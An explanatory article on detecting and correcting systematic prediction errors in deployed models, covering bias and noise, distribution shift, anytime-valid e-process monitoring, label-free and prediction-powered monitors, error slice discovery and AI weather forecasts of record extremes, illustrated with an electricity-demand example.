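# How AI predictive models correct themselves after systematic prediction failures

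## Random error, systematic error and changed conditions

A predictive model is a rule, fitted to past data, that uses known inputs to estimate something not yet known, such as tomorrow's electricity demand or the chance that a card payment is fraudulent. Once the true outcome is known, the model's operators can compare it with the prediction. Most errors scatter around zero and give no reason to change the model. A systematic failure is a pattern of errors that recur in the same direction under the same conditions, so that knowing the conditions helps to predict the next error. In a well-known case, Google Flu Trends, a service that estimated flu cases from web searches, overestimated them for many weeks in a row.

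Correcting a systematic failure means comparing many past predictions with their true outcomes and using the errors to change the model, or a layer added to it, for all later predictions. A language model that rereads and rewrites a draft answer does not make this kind of correction, because it changes one output while its parameters stay the same.

### Residuals, bias and noise

Each evening, a hypothetical model uses the weather forecast and the calendar to predict a country's peak electricity demand for the next day, in gigawatts (GW). If it predicts 40 GW and demand reaches 43 GW, the residual, the observed outcome minus the prediction, is +3 GW. A positive residual means the forecast was too low. A loss function turns the residual into a penalty. Squared loss, the usual choice for quantities, multiplies the residual by itself, so a 3 GW miss gives a penalty of 9 and a 1 GW miss gives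 a penalty of 1. The average squared loss over many predictions is the mean squared error.

On ordinary days this forecaster's residuals average zero, with a standard deviation (their typical distance from the average) of 2 GW. On days above 33 °C, which were rare in its training data, the standard deviation is the same, but demand exceeds the forecast by 3 GW on average. The model's bias under a given condition is its average residual under that condition, and the variance is the standard deviation squared.

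Squared loss splits exactly into these two parts. Write each residual as r = b + e, where b is the bias and e is that day's departure from it. Squaring gives r² = b² + 2be + e². Over many days e averages zero by definition, so the middle term drops out:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

On ordinary days the result is 0² + 2² = 4, and on hot days it is 3² + 2² = 13. Nine of the 13 units on hot days therefore come from a systematic error that a correction could remove. Adding 3 GW to every hot-day forecast would reduce the error on those days to 4. Adding 3 GW to every forecast would also raise the error on ordinary days from 4 to 13, because those forecasts would then be 3 GW too high.

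Real grid forecasts have biases of this sort. *Enhancing Energy System Models Using Better Load Forecasts* (2023) examined the day-ahead forecasts of transmission system operators, the companies that run high-voltage grids, for 2016 to 2019. Actual load exceeded the forecast by 881 MWh on average, about 1.56% of mean load. The forecasts were too low on weekdays and too high at weekends, especially on Saturdays, and successive errors were correlated, so one error could help predict the next. An average over the whole week partly hides this pattern because the weekend errors cancel some of the weekday ones. Errors that look random in a broad average can turn out to be systematic when they are grouped by the right condition, such as the day of the week.

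Some random error remains under any conditions. *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models* (2026) derives this minimum error by comparing the model's forecast with the best forecast the inputs allow, which is the average outcome μ among all cases with those inputs. The outcome is μ plus an unpredictable part ε, and the model's forecast is μ plus the model's own error δ, so the forecast differs from the outcome by δ − ε. If δ and ε are uncorrelated, the mean squared error is the average of δ² plus the average of ε². Refitting can reduce the first term, but the second falls only if the model gets better inputs, such as a humidity reading that explains part of what had looked like chance.

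Textbooks often divide δ further by imagining that someone repeats the training on many fresh samples of data. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give the expected squared error at one input as the sum of noise, the square of the average error across those training samples, and the variance of the prediction from one sample to the next. The operator of a deployed model has only one training sample, so cannot measure the last two separately. The 3 GW shortfall might come from a method too rigid to follow demand in extreme heat, or from training data whose few hot days happened to be unrepresentative. More hot-day data would fix the second problem but not the first. The three-part sum holds only for squared loss. Baygin and colleagues note that classification has analogous ideas but no single identity of the same form.

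Noise can also differ between regimes, the sets of conditions under which data follow one pattern. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) reports that the scaled error of a combined forecast was about 0.84 on days below 15 °C and 0.48 on days above 35 °C. The study attributes this to households deciding from day to day whether to switch heaters on, while summer load is steadier. A large error in one regime therefore does not prove bias, which forecasters can check for by averaging the residuals with their signs kept.

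### Three ways the data can shift

Training data come from some distribution, a pattern of how often each combination of inputs x and outcome y occurs. Probability theory lets one factor that pattern in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

P(y | x) is the distribution of outcomes for given inputs, and P(x | y) is the distribution of inputs for a given outcome. Distribution shift is any difference between the data distribution in training and the one in use. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines the three standard types so that each changes one factor of the joint distribution P(x, y) and keeps the other fixed.

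Covariate shift changes P(x) but not P(y | x). Suppose a hundred-day summer has twenty days above 33 °C instead of two, while demand at any given temperature stays the same. The forecaster was already biased on hot days, and that bias now affects ten times as many days. Mean squared error over the summer rises from 4.18 to 5.8, although the error at any given temperature is unchanged. A model that had captured the true relation at every temperature would remain unbiased after this change.

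Label shift changes P(y) but not P(x | y). The clearest examples are cases where the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. Suppose the grid company also uses transformer temperatures to estimate whether an unmetered district is under heavy load. Heavy load rises from 2% of hours to 10%, but transformers run as hot as before at each load level. By Bayes's rule, a temperature reading that is nine times as common under heavy load as under light load used to imply a 16% chance of heavy load and now implies 50%. A classifier fitted to the old proportions still outputs 16% for that reading.

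Concept shift is a change in P(y | x). For example, after households buy air conditioners, a 34 °C day brings 3 GW more demand than it did when the engineers fitted the model. The model's forecasts for hot days may have been accurate before the change.

Several kinds of change can happen together. Young (2026), in *Extreme heat puts pressure on the electricity system*, reported that Britain had more days above 30 °C in June 2026 than in the whole of the 1980s, which is a change in the inputs. Requests for home air conditioning more than quadrupled during that month's heatwave. These are not yet installations, but as people install the units, the relation between heat and electricity demand will change too. Conditions can also change abruptly. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, describe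 forecasting models that relied on calendar and weather inputs and performed poorly from the start of the pandemic, because neither input reflected business closures and the stay-at-home order.

A run of positive residuals on hot days may also have a cause outside the demand model. PJM (2026), which operates the grid across much of the eastern United States, listed four days in July 2026 on which its load forecast was too low, and on all four the weather was warmer than forecast. Faulty data are more dangerous because they can distort the repair as well as the prediction. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes data corruption, an upstream fault that alters the recorded inputs, from real drift. Corruption changes the observed P(x) but not the relation that the model should learn, so adapting to it makes the model worse. A monitor that tracks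 only the error rate may be unable to tell corruption from real drift. If a faulty thermometer recorded 28 °C on 34-degree days, a refitted forecaster would wrongly raise its predictions for mild weather.

### Four sources of an anomaly

The types of shift describe the data, but to choose a response, an operator must also know how the surprising result relates to the model family, the set of rules that the model can represent. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a small artificial world to separate the possibilities. The inputs are the numbers 1 to 16, each labelled 0 or 1. The current family contains only threshold rules, which assign 0 to numbers below some cutoff and 1 to the rest. Random flips corrupt 8% of the labels. An unexpected label can then have four sources.

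- Noise. The threshold rule is right and a flip caused the miss. The next observation of the same input will probably be normal, and the best response is to do nothing.
- A local exception. One or two particular inputs always carry the opposite label. The learner can record them individually and keep its rule for everything else.
- A change within the family. The threshold moves, say from 4 to 9. A threshold rule still fits, and the learner needs only to estimate the new position.
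- Structure outside the family. The label is 1 only inside an interval and returns to 0 above its upper end. No threshold can reproduce that pattern, so the learner must open a richer family that contains intervals.

All four have counterparts in the electricity example. Suppose the forecaster adds a fixed number of gigawatts for each degree above 20 °C, so its family is the set of straight lines. With normally distributed residuals, demand will exceed the forecast by 4 GW or more on about one ordinary day in 44 through noise alone. A public holiday missing from the calendar, on which demand drops every year, is an exception that one table entry can fix. If each degree starts to add more demand than before, a steeper line fits, and the engineers need only estimate the new slope. But if demand bends upward above 33 °C, no straight line is right on both mild and very hot days, and a line raised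 to fit the hot days will forecast too much demand on others. Such a bend is plausible, since *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience* (2026) fits eight years of hourly Texas demand with a two-part curve in temperature.

Li and colleagues point out that searching a richer family of models takes by far the most resources of these responses. It is also the only response that can use the missing structure. The first few surprising observations are seldom enough to show which response is needed. For example, a single 5 GW forecast error on a 35-degree day is consistent with all four explanations.

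A richer model family also does not always fix a failure that is clearly not random error. In the hot-arid city, every model missed the abrupt start of the heating season, including those given the recorded temperature. The study compared simple local models with deep networks and large pretrained forecasters, so a lack of flexibility is an unlikely cause. A more likely cause is that the inputs did not include the date when households would turn on their heaters.

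### The correction loop

*Self-Healing Machine Learning* (Rauba, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2024) describes repair as a cycle of monitoring, diagnosis, adaptation and testing. Monitoring requires collecting the true outcomes before looking for a pattern in the errors.

| Step | In the electricity example | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|
| Observe outcomes | Meters supply the day's actual peak, and a program stores the residual | Software, after people choose what to record |
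| Detect | A test flags that residuals above 33 °C average well above zero | Software |
| Diagnose | Analysts check the thermometers, the weather forecasts and air-conditioner sales | Mostly people |
| Change the model | The team adds 3 GW on hot days, refits the model or leaves it alone | Software does the fitting; people often approve it |
| Test the change | The old and new versions predict days that neither was fitted to | Software scores them; people oversee release and reversal |

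After the test, the cycle starts again with the new version's residuals, because the change may have made other predictions worse. For example, it may have caused catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier skills when its parameters are updated on new data.

Diagnosis comes before any change to the model because the same drop in accuracy can call for opposite actions. Rauba and colleagues describe a sensor fault that corrupts 80% of the labels in one batch of data. Retraining on that batch makes the model worse than leaving it alone. In their example of the full cycle, a diabetes predictor becomes less accurate, and the system assigns a probability of 95% to bad data, 3% to concept shift and 2% to overfitting. It then proposes either deleting impossible values, such as ages above 200, before retraining, or adding terms that let the inputs interact. It tests both repairs on new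 data and keeps the first. Their prototype uses a language model for the diagnosis, but in ordinary practice people still do most of this work.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and practitioner sources and finds the same division of labour. Statistical tests and alerts mostly run automatically, while people choose the metrics, help to set the thresholds and investigate the causes. Retraining ranges from partly to fully automatic. *MLOps Monitoring at Scale for Digital Platforms* (2025) proposes an arrangement of this kind. A statistical test raises an alert when forecast performance changes relative to a reference batch, and an engineer decides whether to retrain. The study compares this approach with other monitoring strategies, using an established model that forecasts a platform's demand in 32 delivery areas.

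What the automatic part monitors also matters. Changes in the inputs are among the properties that the systems in Naveed and colleagues' review monitor most often, while concept shift is the rarest, appearing in two sources. A system that monitored only inputs would flag a summer with twenty hot days, but it would miss the change if the weather stayed the same and people across the country bought air conditioners. That change shows up only when observed demand is compared with the forecast.

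## Noticing over time that errors have become systematic

Residuals arrive one at a time, so the team that runs a model must repeatedly decide whether the errors so far form a pattern. Suppose the grid company's engineers already suspect that the model makes systematic errors on hot days. Each evening they check a chart of hot-day residuals, planning to act as soon as the average looks too far from zero. This plan produces many more false alarms than a single check would, because random variation could move the average that far on any of those evenings.

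### Why repeated checks inflate false alarms

Suppose the forecaster has no bias on hot days and its residuals have a standard deviation of 2 GW. A standard significance test flags the average of n residuals if it is more than 1.96 × 2/√n GW from zero. If the engineers run the test once, on a date they chose in advance, the chance of a false alarm is 5%. If they run it after every hot day and stop at the first flag, the chance is 14% within five hot days, 25% within 20 and 37% within 100, and it approaches 100% if testing continues indefinitely.

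Scientists make the same mistake when they collect data until a result becomes significant. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites the statistician Anscombe, who called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954, and a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted checking for significance before deciding whether to gather more data. Scientists can avoid the problem by fixing the sample size beforehand, but the engineers cannot, because they want to know about a failure soon after it starts. They need a test that keeps the false-alarm rate below a set limit however often they check.

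### Building an e-process

An e-process is a running measure of the evidence against a null hypothesis, which in this case is that hot-day forecasts have no bias. The engineers also choose an alternative, a bias of 3 GW. The evidence starts at 1. After each hot day they multiply it by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability density of that day's residual r if the bias is 3 GW, divided by its density if the bias is zero. For normally distributed residuals with a standard deviation of 2 GW, the ratio simplifies to

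multiplier = e^(0.75r − 1.125)

A residual above 1.5 GW raises the evidence and a smaller one lowers it. A run of three hot days might look like this:

| Hot day | Residual (GW) | Multiplier | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1 |
| 1 | +3.5 | 4.48 | 4.48 |
| 2 | +1.0 | 0.69 | 3.08 |
| 3 | +4.0 | 6.52 | 20.1 |

The engineers raise an alarm when the evidence reaches 1/α, where α is the false-alarm rate they will accept. For α = 5%, the threshold is 20, and this run crosses it on the third day.

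The method works because the multiplier averages exactly 1 when the null hypothesis is true. Statisticians call any nonnegative quantity whose average under the null is at most 1 an e-value, and the likelihood ratio is the simplest example, as *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) notes. If the forecaster has no bias, the evidence behaves like the money of a gambler who plays a fair game and stakes everything on each round. The gambler may have lucky streaks, but no rule for when to stop can raise the average payout above the initial stake. Ville's inequality, from 1939, turns this fact into a limit on false alarms:

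P(the evidence ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

To see why, suppose the engineers stop as soon as the evidence reaches 20, and let p be the chance that this ever happens when the model has no bias. Those cases alone contribute at least 20p to the average evidence at stopping. That average cannot exceed 1, so p is at most 1/20. The bound holds no matter how many times the engineers check the evidence. *The Anytime-Valid Logrank Test* (2020) points out that it also holds if they stop for an outside reason, such as running out of money, provided the decision does not depend on future data.

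If the bias really is 3 GW, the average hot day adds 0.75 × 3 − 1.125 = 1.125 nats to the natural logarithm of the evidence. An alarm needs ln 20, or about 3.0 nats, so it typically takes about 3.0/1.125 ≈ 2.7 hot days, or three in practice. The alarm comes by the third hot day in about 59% of cases, and the average wait is between three and four hot days because the evidence usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it. This overshoot also makes the bound on false alarms cautious, and the real chance of a false alarm in this example is about 2%.

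*The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that a team can recover some of this slack by committing to stop monitoring after N observations, which allows a threshold below 1/α. If the team continues past N, its probability of a false alarm may exceed α.

The choice of alternative matters more. If the true bias is 1 GW, a test built for 3 GW loses 0.375 nats on an average hot day and will probably never raise an alarm. Ramdas and colleagues describe two remedies. The engineers can estimate the bias from earlier residuals before each new one arrives, or they can divide the initial evidence among several alternatives. If they put half on a bias of 1 GW and half on 3 GW, either half can trigger the alarm by growing 40-fold. By the same calculation as before, a 3 GW bias then takes about 3.3 hot days to detect instead of 2.7, and a 1 GW bias takes about 30.

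In practice, the null hypothesis must also describe each residual correctly given the earlier ones. Successive errors in real grid forecasts are often correlated, and a test that treats them as independent can raise too many false alarms. The starting date also matters, because without a bias the evidence falls by an average of 1.125 nats per hot day. After ten accurate hot days, it would take about ten biased ones for the evidence to return to 1. The engineers could start a new test every summer, but each new test has its own 5% chance of a false alarm.

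### Harmful and harmless shifts

A temperature monitor would flag the summer with twenty hot days whether or not the forecasts for those days were wrong. The shift is harmful if the forecaster has the 3 GW bias in extreme heat, but if the forecaster is accurate there, the alarm wastes the engineers' time. Engineers can avoid alarms about harmless shifts by testing for changes in the model's loss instead of its inputs.

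Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, propose an e-process for any loss z between 0 and 1. It requires no assumption about the shape of the error distribution or the kind of shift. The operator chooses a tolerated average loss ε, and after each outcome the evidence changes by the factor

1 + λ(z − ε)

The operator sets λ, the size of the bet, using only past data. With an alarm threshold of 1/δ, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is then at most δ, by Ville's inequality.

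In the electricity example, let z be 1 when the forecast misses by more than 4 GW and 0 otherwise. Such misses happen on about 5% of ordinary days. Suppose the company tolerates them on 10% of days, and λ is 2. A miss then multiplies the evidence by 2.8, and any other day multiplies it by 0.8. These factors average 1 if misses occur on exactly 10% of days. With a 3 GW bias, misses occur on 31% of hot days, and the evidence grows by about 0.16 nats per day. An alarm takes about 18 hot days, six times as long as with the likelihood-ratio test, because this test ignores the direction and exact size of each error. But it does not require the residuals to be normal.

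### A few true outcomes and many estimated ones

All of these tests need true outcomes. A person may have to check each of a language model's answers, so the operator might have a few verified outcomes and thousands of unverified cases. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses both. A second model estimates the correct labels for the unverified cases, and the verified cases show how far off those estimates are.

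Suppose the second model flags 12% of 1,500 unverified answers as wrong. Among 100 answers that people have checked, it flags 10%, but the people found errors in 15%. The combined estimate is 12% + (15% − 10%) = 17%. Zhang and colleagues also multiply both of the second model's figures by a weight η, which controls how much the estimate relies on them. The two weighted figures are equal on average, so subtracting one from the other leaves the estimate unbiased even if the second model is poor.

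The method, prediction-powered risk monitoring (PPRM), computes a lower limit for the average loss since monitoring began and an upper limit for the loss under normal conditions. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. The lower limit holds at all times at once, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a preset level. Most of the experiments set that level at 25%, compared with 5% in the electricity example. In a check on the language-model task with the level set at 15%, the observed false-alarm rate stayed below it throughout.

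In the image test, Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to the small photographs that a classifier had to label. Each time step supplied one verified label and 15 unverified images. The average loss passed its limit at step 600. PPRM raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the verified labels raised one at about step 800. A monitor without any labels gave no alarm. In the language-model test, harder questions began at step 200 and the average loss passed its limit at step 280. PPRM raised an alarm at about step 500 and the labels-only monitor at about step 530. Compared with the labels-only monitor, PPRM shortened the delay after the limit was passed by about 20% in the first test and 12% in the second, so most of the delay remained. Part of it comes from averaging over the whole history, since a long period of good performance masks a recent failure.

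Detection speed depends on the quality of the second model, which estimates the labels. On the language-model task, the average alarm came at step 450 with GPT-4.1 as the labeller and at step 509 with a much smaller model. A poor labeller can even make detection slower than it would be without estimated labels. Including them widens the range of possible values from [0, 1] to [−η, 1 + η], which loosens the statistical limit, so PPRM is faster only if the estimates reduce the variance enough to compensate. The verified and unverified cases at each step must also come from the same conditions. PPRM suits a company that can pay people to check a random sample of today's answers, but it does not help if today's outcomes have not happened yet.

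### Alarms from disagreement between models

Without recent outcomes, an operator can still check whether models that performed equally well in training now give different predictions. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces a monitor called D3M based on this idea. Such models tend to agree on inputs similar to those that were plentiful in the training data, but they can differ more on unfamiliar inputs, where the training data constrain their predictions less.

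D3M has three steps.

1. The developers train a classifier whose last layer produces a probability distribution over its outputs instead of fixed values. They can sample from it to get many alternative sets of predictions.
2. They draw a batch of held-out inputs from the original conditions, sample 5,000 alternative sets of predictions and record the highest rate of disagreement with the classifier's own predictions. They repeat this for 1,000 batches.
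3. After deployment they compute the same maximum for a batch of new inputs. If it is above the 90th percentile of the recorded values, D3M raises an alarm.

If conditions have not changed, about 10% of batches should exceed that percentile. Nguyen and colleagues tested the monitor on three datasets where a shift was known to reduce accuracy: heart-disease records from new hospitals, CIFAR-10.1 (newly collected photographs in the same categories as the training images) and Camelyon17 (tissue slides from a new hospital). The table gives the share of batches that D3M flagged.

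| Inputs per batch | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 25% | 45% | 93% |
| 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| 200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

A competing method, Detectron, detected more of the heart-disease and CIFAR-10.1 shifts than D3M at 50 inputs (82% and 83%), but it needs the original training data and extra training during deployment. D3M's results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points on heart disease at 50 inputs. The reported rates are probably optimistic, because Nguyen and colleagues tuned the settings partly for high detection rates and counted only runs whose false-alarm rate on held-out data was below 10%.

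D3M also separated a harmful shift from a harmless one in a test on records of more than 200,000 hospital patients, using a model that predicts death within 14 days. When the model was trained on earlier years and applied to later ones, its performance barely fell and D3M raised few alarms. When it was trained on adults aged 18 to 52 and patients over 85 were added, its performance dropped and D3M flagged the change.

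D3M's 10% limit on false alarms applies to each batch, whereas an e-process limits false alarms over the entire monitoring period. An operator who checked one batch a week would expect about five false alarms a year. The theory behind D3M also requires an accurate original classifier. If the alternative models already disagree as much on the training conditions as on the new ones, D3M detects a harmful shift about as often as it raises false alarms, however many inputs it receives.

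### Late outcomes and undetectable shifts

For many models, the true outcome arrives late. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls this delay a "blind period". It lasts days or weeks in card fraud, until customers report charges they did not make, and months or years for insurance claims and some clinical predictions. An e-process remains valid when outcomes are late, because the operator can multiply in the evidence from each outcome whenever it arrives, but the alarm is delayed by the same amount. If the grid company received its meter readings 30 days late, even an alarm that needed only three hot days of data would come a month after the third.

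*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay, 2026) measured how late outcomes delay the detection of errors, using a simulation built from a survey of mental health among technology workers. The classifier predicts whether a person has sought treatment. The researchers weakened the link between treatment and how much a person's condition interferes with work by up to half, in 20 steps that each equaled about 1.7 days of data. The classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. An alarm set to go off at a drop of more than 0.05 first did so after about 10 days when outcomes were available immediately, and after 17 days when they arrived a week late. When outcomes arrived a month or a year late, the alarm did not go off during the simulation.

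This was a pure concept shift, and monitoring the inputs gave no useful warning. One monitor tracked the largest change among 22 inputs. It crossed its alert level at 14 of 21 steps, but some of those alerts came before precision had fallen, and Lafrance and colleagues attribute them to sampling noise. Another monitor checked whether the relationships among the inputs had changed, and it never raised an alert.

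No label-free monitor, however well designed, can detect a concept shift that leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged. Such a monitor uses only the inputs and the model's outputs, which depend only on the inputs. If the distribution of inputs stays the same, so does the distribution of its results, and the monitor raises alarms exactly as often as before. This limit applies to D3M, whose guarantee assumes no concept shift.

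Solozobov tested a combination of label-free indicators on about 590,000 card transactions, with simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days. As expected, the indicators detected every shift that changed the inputs, whether or not the concept also changed, but missed the pure concept shift. Fraudsters can cause such a shift by making their transactions resemble legitimate ones. Some commercial tools estimate accuracy from the model's predicted probabilities, but Solozobov notes that a concept shift makes those probabilities unreliable, and the estimates then tend to be too high.

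A monitor trained on past failures can become outdated, just like the model it watches. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) studied monitors that predict when a robot will fail at a task. Each monitor's score is the chance that it rates a failed run as riskier than a successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On 434 recorded runs of four robot-control models, a monitor trained on an earlier task scored 0.54 after a switch to a new task or a new version of the control model. Refitting just its last layer after every run, using whether the run succeeded, raised the score to 0.66. The same method beat the unchanged monitor on four of five simulated test suites. It works because a robot's success or failure is known soon after each run, whereas the outcomes that credit and clinical models predict take longer to learn.

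## Finding the conditions under which the model fails

An alarm shows that a model's losses have risen, but often not under which conditions. The grid company's engineers suspected hot days from the start and only had to test that. The operator of an image classifier may have no such suspicion, and image data has no column like temperature to sort by. Error slice discovery searches for the conditions automatically. An error slice is a group of cases that have something recognisable in common and on which the model does clearly worse than it does overall.

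Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, state the problem formally. The analyst has a fixed model and a validation set, which is held-out data with known outcomes. Training data would be of little use, because a large network fits them almost perfectly and makes few errors on them. A slicing rule marks each case as inside or outside a group S, and S is an error slice if

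average loss in S > average loss over all cases + ε

The analyst chooses the margin ε. The group should also be as coherent as possible, so that a person can interpret it. Selecting by loss alone would just list the model's worst misses. The grid company's twenty worst days of the year would mix hot days with holidays and bad luck, so they would not help predict the next error.

### Searching by similarity

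Yu and colleagues' method, MCSD, measures coherence geometrically. A pretrained network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. The method links every case to its nearest neighbours among the embeddings. A group is coherent if its members have many links to one another. MCSD then gives each case i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and looks for the weights that maximise

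Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ + λ Σᵢⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on case i, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if j is one of i's nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise. The weights can add up to at most a fixed share of the dataset, and the cases with the largest weights form the slice. If λ is 0, the method picks the cases with the highest losses. With a larger λ, the method favours close neighbours, even if the model got some of them right.

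The benchmark dcbench has 886 test settings, each with an image classifier and a known weak group. Precision at 10 is the share of a method's ten top-ranked cases that belong to the weak group. Where the weakness came from a misleading correlation in the training data, MCSD scored 47% and an earlier method, Domino, scored 36%. MCSD scored 61% to Domino's 53% where the group was rare in training, and 61% to 52% where its labels were noisy. Even with MCSD, about four or five of the top ten cases came from outside the group. MCSD also had the highest coherence scores, but coherence is part of what it maximises, so the precision scores are better evidence.

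In a set of celebrity photographs, a classifier recognised blond hair in 76% of blond people but in only 34% of the slice that MCSD found. The sampled images from that slice all showed men, so the classifier had probably learned to associate blond hair with women. For a detector trained on road scenes, the pedestrian and traffic light slices both consisted of night scenes. In chest X-rays of ill patients, the slice contained only frontal views.

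MCSD returns a set of cases but doesn't identify what they have in common. Someone has to work that out from a sample, and may guess wrong. For online comments, Yu and colleagues asked ChatGPT to compare ten comments from the set with ten from the whole category, then checked its answer themselves. The method also depends on the embedding. If the pretrained network gives similar embeddings to images from a faulty camera and a working one, MCSD is unlikely to separate them.

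### Searching by named concepts

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) gets names for the failure conditions directly by using a concept bottleneck model. This kind of network first predicts concepts that people have named, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. Analysts can therefore overwrite one concept and see how the predicted label changes.

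1. Taking only the misclassified validation cases, it sets each concept to present or absent and measures how far the label probabilities move. It keeps the concepts with the largest effect for each class.
2. It clusters the misclassified cases by their predicted values for those concepts. Extra terms in the clustering loss favour groups whose members share the same true concepts and the same predicted ones.
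3. For each cluster, it lists the concepts whose change would most affect which cluster a case belongs to.

Konforti and colleagues tested CB-SLICE on four datasets, each with two known weak groups. The table gives precision at 10 for networks whose two stages they trained together.

| Dataset | Known weak groups | CB-SLICE | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land birds on water, water birds on land | 0.83 | 0.62 |
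| CelebA | Blond men, women with heavy make-up | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| MetaShift | Cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| MNIST-Sum (adding two digits) | Pairs of 1s without the usual red colour, rare pairs of 2s | 1.00 | 0.41 |

In one Waterbirds slice, the network classified some land birds as water birds, and CB-SLICE traced the errors largely to a wrong prediction of the concept "medium size". About 94% of medium-sized birds in the dataset are water birds. The background alone could not explain the errors, because the network classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly.

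CB-SLICE needs a concept bottleneck model and a complete, accurate set of concept labels, and it cannot name a condition missing from that set. It also analyzes only errors, so a cluster labelled "lake" might describe a condition under which the network usually succeeds. An analyst still has to calculate the error rate over all cases that fit the description.

A third approach starts from written hypotheses about when the model fails. In *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), language models propose conditions such as "bicycle at night", and a vision-language model scores how well each object fits each one. The method keeps a hypothesis only if the detector's errors become more frequent as the fit improves. This test helps because a high error rate in one group can arise by chance from noisy grouping, especially when the group was picked as the worst of many. On a benchmark of object-detection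 errors, the method's precision at 10 was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best competing method.

### The trap of selecting cases by outcome

Yu and colleagues used the true label to search for slices separately among people with and without blond hair. This is useful for understanding a failure, but an operator cannot apply a rule about blond men to new photographs when hair colour is what the model must predict. A worse problem is that grouping by outcome can make a perfect model appear to have a systematic error.

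Suppose the afternoon temperature in a town differs from its seasonal average by Y = P + N. P is the part that a forecaster can work out in advance, with variance 3, and N is chance, with variance 1. The two are independent and normally distributed around zero. The ideal forecast is P, and its errors average zero. The variance of Y is 4. Now take only the days that turned out to be 4 °C above average. The mean forecast for those days is

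E[P | Y = 4] = 3/(3 + 1) × 4 = 3

On days 4 °C above average, the ideal forecast is 1 °C too low on average, because chance also pushed the temperature up on most of those days. The shortfall is a quarter of the temperature's departure from average, so it is 0.5 °C on days 2 °C above average and 1.5 °C on days 6 °C above. In a plot of these errors, even the ideal forecast would appear to fail more badly as conditions become more extreme.

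Grouping the same days by forecast removes the effect. Days forecast to be 3 °C above average are, on average, 3 °C above average. An engineer misled by the first calculation might increase every forecast's departure from average by a third, so that the mean forecast for days that were 4 °C above average becomes 4 °C above average. Days originally forecast to be 3 °C above average would then have forecasts 1 °C too high on average, and the mean squared error over all days would rise from 1 to 1.33.

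Statisticians call the resulting incentive the forecaster's dilemma. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains that if people judge forecasts only after a catastrophe, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy", since nobody counts the false alarms. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping cases by the predicted value and averaging the outcomes in each group. Grouping by any input known beforehand is equally safe. The grid company should therefore examine days with a forecast temperature above 33 °C. Days of record demand would be a biased sample. So would days with a recorded temperature above 33 °C, because they include a disproportionate number of days when the weather forecast was too low, such as PJM's four days in July 2026.

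### AI weather forecasts of record extremes

This trap is central to a dispute about weather models. Physics-based models calculate future weather from equations that describe the atmosphere. A leading example is HRES, the high-resolution model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). AI models such as GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi learn instead from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather. Developers usually train them to minimise squared or absolute error, so their forecasts, like P in the example, fall near the middle of the range of possible outcomes.

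Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, took the highest and lowest values in ERA5 for 1979 to 2017 as the records for each grid cell and calendar month. Weather in 2020 broke these records 162,751 times for heat, 32,991 times for cold and 53,345 times for wind. The AI models mostly had smaller errors than the physics-based model HRES over all land data for that year, but HRES had smaller errors on the record cases at almost every lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks). The AI models underestimated the records, and the shortfall grew almost linearly with the margin by which the previous record was broken.

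Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation, as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme values in their training data. Co-author Sebastian Engelke said in a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release (KIT, 2026) that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

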